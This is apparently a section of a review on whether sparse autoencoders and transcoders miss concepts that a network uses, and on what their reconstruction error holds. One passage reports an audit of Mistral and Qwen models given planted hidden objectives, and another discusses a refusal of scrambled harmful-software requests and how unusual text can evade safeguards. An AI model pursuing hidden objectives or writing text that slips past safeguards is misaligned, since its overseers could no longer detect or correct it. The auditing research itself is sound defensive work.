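SAEs with wider dictionaries fill some gaps. The two larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found no related latents near the same place in the smallest one. Many of the extra latents, however, come from feature splitting. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

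As a result, a wider SAE is not always better at isolating a given concept. Leask and others found that larger SAEs contain some information absent from smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), they also tested how well the best single latent could detect known concepts in eight datasets. Accuracy depended on the SAE's width in a complicated way that varied between datasets.

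Newer measurements on images gave similar results. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE latents with concepts that people marked in photographs. With one SAE design, BatchTopK, latents matched concepts best in a dictionary of only 512 latents and less well in larger ones. The match also depended on how common the concept was, as it did for Claude. These SAEs work on whole-image vectors from vision models and are far smaller than Anthropic's, so the best dictionary size for a language model could be very different.

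### Concepts scattered over several latents

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have the same difficulty with concepts that are too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. Each latent they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the latents in larger CLTs tended to be less general.

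In one sense the network certainly has this concept, because it has to raise the score of the token "during" every time. A search for one latent that represents it would still fail. The CLT may not be wrong, though, because the network might prepare the word in several ways, for instance one for historical periods and another for medical procedures, with only the final output shared. The test can't distinguish this from a case where the network has a general feature and the CLT has split it.

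When a concept is spread across several latents, Ameisen and colleagues group the related latents by hand. They find this useful but laborious, and think it probably loses information. Smaller CLTs would have broader latents but capture less of the network's computation.

How often a search needs a group of latents seems to depend on the sparsity method. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests SAEs on 15 concepts, including image classes such as "chain saw" and the star ratings of reviews. With ReLU SAEs, a combination of latents identified 13 of the 15 concepts better than any single latent. When the comparison also included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A combination counted a concept as present only when all its latents were active, so adding a latent removed false alarms but also missed some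 true examples, and beyond a certain point adding more made identification worse.

Finding the right group of latents can be difficult. One could compare sentences about Camden with sentences about Leeds and collect the latents that differ. This works best if the set of active latents behaves like a list of the concepts in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that SAE latents behave this way on synthetic inputs in a toy model. On natural text, however, how much the set changed did not match how much the meaning changed for a human reader. The collected latents might therefore include many unrelated to boroughs.

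Sometimes the important latent is an inactive one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for being unable to answer a question, which other latents suppress when the question is about a familiar name. This suppression partly explains the model's answer to a question about Michael Jordan, but a search that checks only active latents on prompts the model answers confidently would miss it. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

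### The verb latents as a positive control

The late-layer verb latents in Gemma 2 2B are a different kind of positive control, because the evidence that the network has the concept comes from the per-layer transcoders, while the failed search was in the CLT. The 11 hits and no false alarms come from only 20 prompts of each type, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

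The researchers argue that a CLT could reasonably fold these latents into a latent for the MIT licence if they were active only in that licence, but the latents are also active in unrelated lists. However, they looked for a counterpart in the CLT's graphs for the licence prompt, so the CLT could have a similar latent that was inactive on that prompt. The case also lacks ground truth, and one concept is not enough to estimate a miss rate.

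### Two-word phrases and probe scores

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a much larger test, with 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", "prime factors" and "public health". They started with a billion tokens of web text and kept phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times. From these they took the phrases with the highest

$$\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which compares how often the words $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

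For each phrase, they collected 1,600 examples that contained it, 800 that contained only its first word and 800 that contained only its second. They trained classifiers to detect the phrase, each using the activity of a single latent or neuron in one of the network's first six layers, and kept the best one. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random example with the phrase gets a higher value than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

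As a simpler check, they also looked at whether the web text that most strongly activated the chosen latent or neuron contained the phrase.

| Network | Units searched | Average AUC with one unit, by layer | Top example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 0.96 to 0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.6% |
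| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder, Matryoshka training | 0.98 to 0.99 | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder, ordinary training | similar | 2.6% |

(Matryoshka training makes the transcoder predict the output with various fractions of its latents as well as with all of them.)

The two Qwen transcoders had nearly the same AUC, but the latent chosen from one had the right top example eight times as often as the latent chosen from the other. A classifier that could combine eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B also had a high AUC (0.98 to 0.99), although hardly any single neuron was specific to a phrase.

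A latent can score well without being dedicated to the phrase because the phrase is far more common in the test examples than in ordinary text. Half of the test examples contain it, but in ordinary text it may occur only three times in a million tokens. Suppose a latent is active on 99% of the examples with the phrase, on 1% of those without it, and on 1% of ordinary tokens. Its AUC is 0.99. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would be active on the phrase about three times and on other things about 10,000 times, so someone reading through its activations would not label it "public health".

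A classifier that uses several units can also combine a neuron for "public" with one for medicine, much as a probe can detect dog heads from units for snouts and fur. A high score is then good evidence that the network has the concept in the probe sense, but not that the surrogate has a latent for it.

The 24.4% of phrases that failed the top-example check in Gemma 3 4B are not all missing from the transcoder. The classifier might have picked a broad latent that slightly outscored a dedicated one, or the dedicated latent's strongest example might have been a variant of the phrase. But these are common phrases, and they fail often enough to be a problem for anyone who relies on one latent per concept. Qwen's results were different, so a miss rate measured on one transcoder can't be assumed to hold for another.

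Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at this task, but that is not typical. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested eight networks on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and others used to test SAEs. In every network, the best single neuron outscored the best single transcoder latent on average, by 0.011 to 0.071 AUC. Neurons may also become more specific in networks with many experts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which routes among 128 experts per layer, the chosen neuron's top example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time.

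### One label for many latents

Even when a latent exists, people usually find it through its label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 latents, and 82.1% of the latents shared their label with at least one other.

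McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of latent. If label $a$ covers $n_a$ of the $N$ latents, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label is on average

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

This comes to 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents ($2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$).

The collection probably overstates how often latents share a label. It comes from a study of circuits, and nearly all the most frequent labels concern singular and plural forms. Many of the shared labels also belong to latents in different layers, where one would expect the same concept to recur. Still, the labels omit real differences that the experts recorded in their notes. The experts described various "plural nouns" latents as active in algebra, in scientific text or mainly in certain grammatical positions. A search of the labels for plural nouns in algebra would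 therefore find nothing, although a latent for roughly that exists.

The usual automated scores don't detect this problem. They measure how well a label predicts when its latent is active, and "plural nouns" can score well for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a stricter test with pairs of similar latents. A judge sees one text that activates only the first latent and another that activates only the second, and uses the first latent's label to tell them apart. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right only half the time.

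Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled arithmetic latents from example texts, even though addition is simple enough to check every case. They thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next, but it was active when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Concepts such as refusal have no complete set of cases that would reveal such a mistake.

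### Latents that miss their own concept

A correctly labelled latent can still be inactive on many examples of its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activated each latent and had a language model write ten similar ones. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain these low rates. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

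Most of the tested latents therefore did well, but the test excluded the latents that matter most for rare concepts. A latent had to activate on at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, so one that is active on one token in 100,000 would have just enough examples to qualify. The test also excluded latents that stopped activating when a text was shortened. Together, these rules removed 79% of the latents in SAEs of this width.

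Wider SAEs also had less sensitive latents. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Feature absorption is one likely cause. Rare concepts need wide dictionaries, so anyone searching for a rare concept has to use latents that are less reliable on average. Tian and colleagues left transcoders to future work.

Varied inputs reduce this risk. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 would be inactive on a single prompt 80% of the time, but inactive on all of ten independent prompts only 11% of the time. If the boroughs search used only one prompt for each borough, it may have missed some latents.

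### Latents that track a word instead of an idea

The opposite mistake is to accept a latent as representing the concept when it only responds to words that accompany the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested SAE latents that other researchers' methods would identify as representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

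They then inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most, such as "wait" or "let", into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. Some of these effects were small, but 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect in the 14 main combinations.

For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model suggested what each one responds to and tried to produce counterexamples. One counterexample was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began "Okay, the biggest issue", which has the style of written-out reasoning but is not a chain of reasoning. The language model also rewrote real reasoning in a different style that no longer activated the latent. None of the 248 latents passed.

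Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse models might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as the word "wait", that adds a vector of length 1 in one fixed direction. The reasoning itself also adds a vector of average squared length 1, but spread randomly over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ shrinks each activation by 0.25, so the cue keeps an activation of 0.75. Almost all the other components are smaller than 0.25 and become zero. By their theorem, at most 1.4% of the reasoning vector's squared length survives, even if the dictionary has a latent for every direction.

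The models can evidently solve problems that take several steps, but a network can reason without a variable that means "I am reasoning", so counting this as a failed positive control would go too far. Ma and colleagues also allow that the information may be spread over many latents or stored nonlinearly. Their test is also strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It would be useful to know how many latents with well-established meanings would pass the same test.

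A latent of this kind can lead someone to claim wrongly that the model is not representing a concept in a particular text. For example, a latent labelled "deception" might actually respond to words such as "lie" and "trick". It would then be inactive on a deceptive message without such words, and someone relying on the label might conclude that the model is not representing deception there.

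## What the surrogate's error contains

If the surrogate's error holds information that the network uses, a concept can be missing from every latent and still affect what the network does. Searching only the latents would do little harm if the error were just noise.

Researchers often call the unexplained part of a network "dark matter". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the name refers to several quantities, including the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the share of influence in an attribution graph that comes from error nodes. Most experiments on the error vector itself have used SAEs.

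### Predicting the error from the activation

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well a linear map from an activation $x$ predicts the SAE's error $e$ on that activation.

1. Run Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. Drop the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct. This leaves about 247,000 activations.
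2. Record the error of a public SAE on each activation.
3. On 150,000 of the activations, find the matrix $B$ that minimises the average of $\lVert Bx-e\rVert^2$.
4. On the other 97,000, measure how much of the error's variance $Bx$ explains.

They also fitted a single vector $a$ so that $a\cdot x$ predicts the squared length of the error. Their headline result is that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its squared length can be predicted from the activation. Individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length. The 90% means that we can predict fairly reliably from the activation at which tokens the SAE will do badly, not that we understand nine tenths of the error.

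$B$ does more than make up for the reconstructions being about 10% too short. If that were all it did, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

Missed features would explain both results. Suppose the SAE has no latent for London boroughs, and the borough direction $f$ has length 1 and is at right angles to everything the SAE reconstructs. At a token where the feature has strength $s$, it adds $sf$ to the error. Multiplying $x$ by $ff^\top$ gives $sf$, so this part of the error is perfectly predictable from $x$.

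The error's squared length can be predicted in a similar way. Suppose the SAE misses two features at right angles, whose strengths are always 1 and 2 when they are active. With $a=f_1+2f_2$, the prediction is 1 when only the first is active, 4 when only the second is, and 5 when both are, which are the correct squared lengths.

### Error that the SAE introduces

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three parts. Suppose the network's features have directions $f_i$ and strengths $w_i$, and the SAE has learned the first $m$ of them imperfectly, as $\hat f_i$ and $\hat w_i$. Then

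$$e=\underbrace{\sum_{i>m}w_if_i}_{\text{missed features}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_if_i-\hat w_i\hat f_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}+\text{dense part}.$$

The dense part is anything not made up of a few active directions, such as noise or nonlinear features. Introduced error comes from the SAE's own inaccuracies, and a linear map should predict it poorly because the SAE is a nonlinear function of $x$.

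For example, suppose a borough latent has a threshold of 0.5, and the feature's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The error then contains the whole feature when its strength is below the threshold and none of it above. The best straight-line prediction from the feature's strength explains only 20% of the variation in this error. The error counts as introduced under the definition above, because the SAE has a latent for the feature. Introduced error can therefore hold information about concepts, in this case the borough signals too weak to activate the latent.

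Engels and colleagues think that the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of missed features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear remainder is mostly introduced error. To test this, they chose an SAE with 16,000 latents for which the two parts of the error were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and neither SAE explained half of the variance in its target. The results suggest that the nonlinear part contains some missed features, though fewer than the linear part.

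The researchers also tested the method on artificial activations. They took an SAE's reconstructions, in which they knew every feature, then hid some of the latents and added noise. Noise in the activations represented the dense part, and noise in the SAE's output represented introduced error. The estimates of the two parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise. The test failed on sums of random vectors, where the estimates depended on how many features were hidden even without noise. The split therefore relies on the assumption that a network's features are arranged much like an SAE's latents.

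Engels and colleagues kept the decoder vectors of existing SAEs and replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents at each token. This lowered total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error. The search could use no more active latents than the original SAE, so it may have had to leave out the same weak features.

### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Wider SAEs have less error overall than narrower ones, but mostly have high error on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. The predictions got worse as the difference in width grew, but remained fairly accurate.

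We would expect this if extra latents reduce only one part of the error. Suppose missed features contribute 2 units of squared error at each of two tokens, while the other parts contribute 8 at the first token and 3 at the second. If a wider SAE halves the contribution of missed features, the total falls from 10 to 9 at the first token and from 5 to 4 at the second, so the first token still has the larger error.

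Measurements of each part agree with this account. On a sample of tokens, the linear part shrank as the SAEs got wider, and the nonlinear part stayed about the same. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part's share of the total variance was roughly constant across widths. That share fell somewhat with width in other layers, and it also fell when more latents could be active.

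If these trends continue, some error will remain however wide the SAE is. Other researchers have fitted SAE error with a curve that levels off above zero, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the cause of this remaining error is unresolved. Searching for a concept in wider and wider SAEs may therefore leave part of the activation unsearched each time, often at the same difficult tokens.

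### What errors do to the output

The network's predictions also depend on the error. When Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activation, the model's prediction loss rose. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so later layers evidently respond to both.

In an earlier experiment on GPT2-small, replacing residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions did. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. This looked like evidence that SAEs systematically leave out the information that matters most for the network's predictions.

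Later work by Heimersheim and others, which Engels and colleagues cite, found that a random direction is a poor comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, GPT2-small has 768 dimensions, and if later layers respond strongly to only 100 of them, about 13% of a random error's squared length falls in those 100. When the researchers instead compared SAE errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, the errors no longer had a larger effect. So SAE errors disturb the network about as much as ordinary differences between texts do. They are clearly more than harmless noise, but the original comparison is not evidence that they contain especially important concepts.

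An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives a better idea of what SAE errors can contain. The researchers used phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". In all but the last two layers, they replaced the SAE errors at the last word with their averages over many phrases. The model's score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is its normal performance and 0 is its performance with every latent and error averaged out. Resetting about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

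The errors in earlier layers seem to have helped the network compute those latents. A commenter suggested that the averaged errors might have given later layers unnatural inputs. That may be part of the explanation, but swapping in errors from a phrase with the other grammatical number also pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors carried information about the particular phrase. Someone who searched only the earlier layers could have missed that information. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

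Errors are also hard to trace to a source. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into that layer. These outputs explained only 6% to 10% of the error.

### A refusal with no traceable source

The clearest example of the problem in a surrogate for a deployed model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused a request in scrambled spelling for harmful software. Ameisen and colleagues found latents related to refusal where the reply begins, but they could not trace what had activated those latents because of the error nodes at the scrambled words.

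The network may have refused because it decoded the words and recognised the purpose of the software, or because it treats scrambled spelling as suspicious in itself. These concepts have different consequences for safety, and the graph cannot show which one the network used. A person who searched the latents at those words would probably have found neither concept.

Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by this failure, because the prompt is unlike typical text and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) probably predicts the network's activity poorly on it. They also say that their dictionaries are too small to have a latent for every concept the model might know. If a latent for harmful software exists but is inactive on scrambled text, training on more unusual text might help more than a wider dictionary. People trying to get around a model's safeguards have a reason to write unusual text,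 so a surrogate may be least informative on some of the inputs that matter most.

### Detecting defects from the error alone

In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) measured how much useful information the error can hold. They used PatchCore, a program that looks for defects in photographs of objects such as circuit boards. PatchCore compares each patch of a photograph with stored patches from normal examples and treats a large distance from the nearest one as a sign of a defect. They trained SAEs to reconstruct the difference between each patch and its nearest match, then ran the detector on different parts of that difference.

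| Input to the detector | Average AUC over 40 types of object and scene |
|---|---|
| Full difference | 0.872 |
| SAE reconstruction only | 0.837 |
| SAE error only | 0.870 |

The detector got worse when the error was dropped, but it did almost as well with the error alone as with the full difference. The latents and the error must therefore hold much of the same information. De Santis and colleagues keep the error when they edit latents, because it may contain signs of defects unlike those in the SAE's training images.

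These SAEs had only 64 latents, with four active at a time, and were often trained on only about 20 images. Their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the target, so they could account for at most about a quarter of its squared length. It's not surprising that the remaining three quarters were informative, and a good surrogate for a language model would leave a much smaller share. The error also isn't always useful, since the detector did about 10% better without it on circuit boards in another benchmark.

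### A second dictionary for the error

An obvious response is to train another sparse model on what the first one leaves out. Wu and Che did this in a slightly different setting in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). They trained one dictionary on the activations of four language models together. For a fifth model, they kept the latents fixed and fitted only a linear decoder. They then trained a second SAE on the part of that model's activations that the decoder could not reproduce.

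To test the method, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen models three hidden objectives, one at a time, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy. They ranked the second SAE's latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A latent for the objective ranked first in all six runs, three per model family. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder, a sparse model trained on two networks at once. When Wu and Che suppressed the second SAE's top six directions, the models stopped pursuing the objectives, and their behaviour on the control prompts did not change.

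This shows that the leftover part of an activation can contain a concept that people can find, label and test. But the comparison with the other methods was uneven. For the dessert objective on Mistral, about 59% of the second SAE's training tokens came from transcripts that showed the planted behaviour. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder each had 400 million training tokens, in which the behaviour was presumably much rarer, and rare concepts are less likely to get a latent. The ranking also required transcripts of the behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what to look for won't have them.

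The leftover part also depends on the reference models. Wu and Che point out that a mechanism all of them share counts as normal and will not show up in the leftover part. For instance, if all four had learned to flatter their users, the second SAE might contain no trace of the fifth model's flattery.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, a concept's chance of having a latent depended on its frequency multiplied by the number of working latents. Training an SAE on text where a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens instead of once in 100,000 would make that product 100 times as large. But researchers would first have to know which text to choose. The rule also predicts a benefit only if the relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's training text, and that is uncertain.

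Each additional dictionary leaves its own error. Wu and Che's second SAE left only about 6% of the variance unexplained at the end of training, but it had 4,096 latents for about 17,000 tokens, or roughly one latent for every four tokens, so it could have memorised much of its data. The two SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on error vectors left more than half of the variance unexplained.

Suppose a first dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and each further one leaves 55% of what remains. Two more dictionaries would reduce the error to 6%. The borough concept in the earlier calculation accounted for two millionths of the variance. Bringing the error below that would take 20 dictionaries after the first, or more if the remainder gets harder to model, as Engels and colleagues' results suggest. The concept could then no longer sit entirely in the error, but it might still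 be spread over latents that nobody would label "London borough".

### How a transcoder's error differs

Because a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output $y$ from its input $x$, it can also fail to imitate the block's calculation. Write $\tilde y$ for the closest that its decoder vectors could come to $y$ with the permitted number of active latents. The error is then

$$y-\hat y=(y-\tilde y)+(\tilde y-\hat y).$$

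The first term of the surrogate's error is the part of the block's output that the decoder vectors cannot express. The second arises when the encoder activates the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths. SAEs have a similar second term, but encoding is harder for a transcoder because each latent must compute its activation from the block's input in one step.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a latent adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, because together those two sums use the same four contributions. So no single latent of this kind can represent "the sum is 5". An MLP block can still write that feature to its output by combining several neurons, and an SAE trained on the output could have one latent for it. A transcoder needs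 several narrower latents, and any sums they don't cover go into its error. A large transcoder error may therefore come from copying the calculation imperfectly, rather than from concepts the decoder lacks.

Engels and colleagues tested only SAEs, and their linear test would need care with transcoders. In a skip transcoder, the linear path $W_{\mathrm{skip}}x$ is free to reduce the squared error in any way it can. If training finds the best values for this path and for the bias, the error has an average of zero and

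$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat y)\,x^\top\right]=0,$$

so no linear map from $x$ can predict any of it on the training data. The test would find no linear part, even if the transcoder lacked latents for many features. Whatever those features contributed linearly would be in the skip path.

If a cross-layer transcoder has no latent for a feature, the omission can add to the error at every layer the latent would have written to. A dozen error nodes in a graph may therefore all come from one missed feature.

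## Audits and studies that report absence

Researchers sometimes conclude from a surrogate that a network lacks something, even though surrogates can miss concepts in many ways. Two studies from 2026 used the same open transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, and both reported that small models lack something that larger ones have.

### A missing memory circuit

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied software that lets a language model remember facts from one conversation to the next. In mem0, a widely used system of this kind, the model does three jobs, each with its own prompt. It picks out facts about the user (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts (Manage), and answers questions using the stored facts (Read).

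For each job and each model, they took the following steps.

1. Trace attribution graphs for 200 prompts that the model handled correctly.
2. Using 70% of the graphs, find the ten latents that recur most often.
3. On the other 60 prompts, set those latents to zero and record how much the probability of the model's top token changes.
4. Do the same with random active latents from the same layers, and take the difference between the two effects.

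| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, the differences for Write and Read were too small to distinguish from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that models can sort memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. They define "no detectable signal" narrowly, as no detectable effect within the part of the network they traced, but elsewhere they write of the "absence of extractive circuits" in the 0.6B model. They argue that poor transcoders cannot explain this absence, because the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts.

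Their controls rule out some explanations. The confidence intervals are narrow, so the ten latents for Write probably change the top token's probability by at most about one percentage point more than random latents do. For Read, the limit is about three points. Gemma 3 showed the same order, with a clear effect for Manage at 1B and for all three jobs at 4B, so the pattern is not limited to Qwen.

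The 98.7% figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from 150 prompts and concerns one token at a fixed point in a rigid format. It is unclear whether Mao and colleagues added the surrogate errors back in for this test, as they did when tracing graphs. If they did, a close match was guaranteed. The average KL divergence was only 0.0004, which would be remarkably low if every MLP block had been replaced and the errors could build up. Even if they did not add the errors back, matching outputs would not show that the surrogate has a latent for each step.

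A bigger problem is that the 0.6B model can sometimes do the task. It answered 34% of the test questions correctly, and the traced prompts were all ones it got right. Something in the network must pick out the right facts on those prompts.

Attention may perform much of this computation, since answering from a text in the prompt can largely consist of copying words. The transcoders do not model attention, and Mao and colleagues held it fixed. The computation may also be spread over more than ten latents. When Mao and colleagues removed up to 100 latents from the 8B model, the effect for Write rose from 0.224 to 0.358, which they took as a sign that larger models spread the computation more widely. They report no such test for the 0.6B model, where it would matter most.

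A network can also use a feature and still work when someone removes it, because another pathway takes over. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

The result also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with A-MEM, a second memory system that asks the model for keywords and tags instead of sentences. With those prompts, the 0.6B model did show a sizeable effect for Write, so they limit their claim about the order to mem0. The choice of transcoder also affects the result. On Gemma 3 4B, a different transcoder lowered the effect from 0.29 to 0.20 for Write and from 0.33 to 0.22 for Read.

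The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that, under mem0's prompts, the ten most recurrent latents matter little to Write and Read in the 0.6B model. The model's lower accuracy is enough to show, without a transcoder, that it is worse at using memories.

### Planning that appears with scale

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has better behavioural evidence for its conclusions. It counts a model as planning if the model represents a later word and that representation causes it to output both that word and earlier words that fit it. One test uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant".

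The 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always produced "a". The larger models had latents for the upcoming word that were already active before the article. Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Multiplying random latents did not help. The two smallest models had very few latents for the upcoming word.

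A second task makes it unlikely that the small models simply couldn't work out which word was coming. In this task, the model counts animals and must choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. When given the wrong verb, the small models still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer but did not use it to choose the verb.

A worse surrogate is not an obvious explanation either. All the transcoders have 163,840 latents, so the smallest model has the most latents relative to its size. According to Mao and colleagues, the 0.6B and 14B models also use the same sparser type of transcoder, yet only the 14B model has many planning latents.

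Together, the failed search and the failed behaviour are good evidence that the small models do not use the upcoming word to choose the article on these prompts. They are much weaker evidence that the models have no feature for "accountant" at that point, because the models might have one that no latent matches or that later layers ignore. Similarly, latents for numbers above three were less common in the counting task, and the researchers say they could not tell whether the model lacks such features or the transcoders miss them.

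They also devised a test that can detect missed features. Chinese uses measure words between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "three loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. In ten test sentences, the researchers found latents for the upcoming noun but often none for the specific measure word. They then replaced one sentence's noun latents with another's. The measure word switched as expected in up to 52% of cases when later MLP blocks could respond to the change, and the effect was about half as large when the researchers blocked those responses.

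The difference suggests that later blocks help turn the noun into a measure word, even where the transcoders have no latent for that step. However, the test needs a planning latent to start from, so it can't show whether the smallest models have planning features that their transcoders miss.

The conclusion about poetry is less secure. The researchers swapped latents for one rhyme with latents for another at the end of a couplet's first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This suggests that the models do not build the line around its ending. But the rule for identifying rhyme latents found only some of them, so the intervention may have changed only part of a plan.

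### An audit of erased concepts

Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it no longer draws something, such as cats, a painter's style or nudity. Developers usually check the result by looking at the edited model's images. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether changing the edited model's activations could still make it draw the concept. They used SAEs, not transcoders, on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4.

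They applied each of six erasure methods to 13 concepts, giving 78 cases. In 67 of these, they had enough images which the original model drew correctly but the edited model did not.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene.
2. Find the three blocks of the network where the original model responds most strongly to the difference, and train an SAE on the original model's activations at each.
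3. In each SAE, choose the ten latents whose response to the concept weakened most after the edit.
4. Add the original model's response on those 30 latents to the edited model's activations, and let it generate images of new scenes.
5. Do the same with random latents. Count the concept as recovered if a detector finds it significantly more often with the chosen latents, by at least 20 percentage points.

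They tried two rules for ranking the blocks. With one rule they recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 cases, and with the other in 37. At least one rule worked in 40 cases. These were 26 of the 28 cases with objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 with styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

The recovery rates are exploratory, because Shi and colleagues reused some test scenes while still making choices about the method. In the main results, the detector found a cat in 76% of images after one erasure method. In a fresh test with settings fixed in advance, it found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random latents. However, human raters recognised both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images sampled from the same case, compared with 1 of 20 for random latents.

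A recovery shows that the erased model can still draw a cat when a suitable direction is added, so the lack of cats in its ordinary images is not evidence that it has lost this ability. A recovery does not prove that the erased model had kept the concept, because the added direction comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that this direction could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. The direction may also act through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a language-model experiment in which an edit changed the answer in this way.

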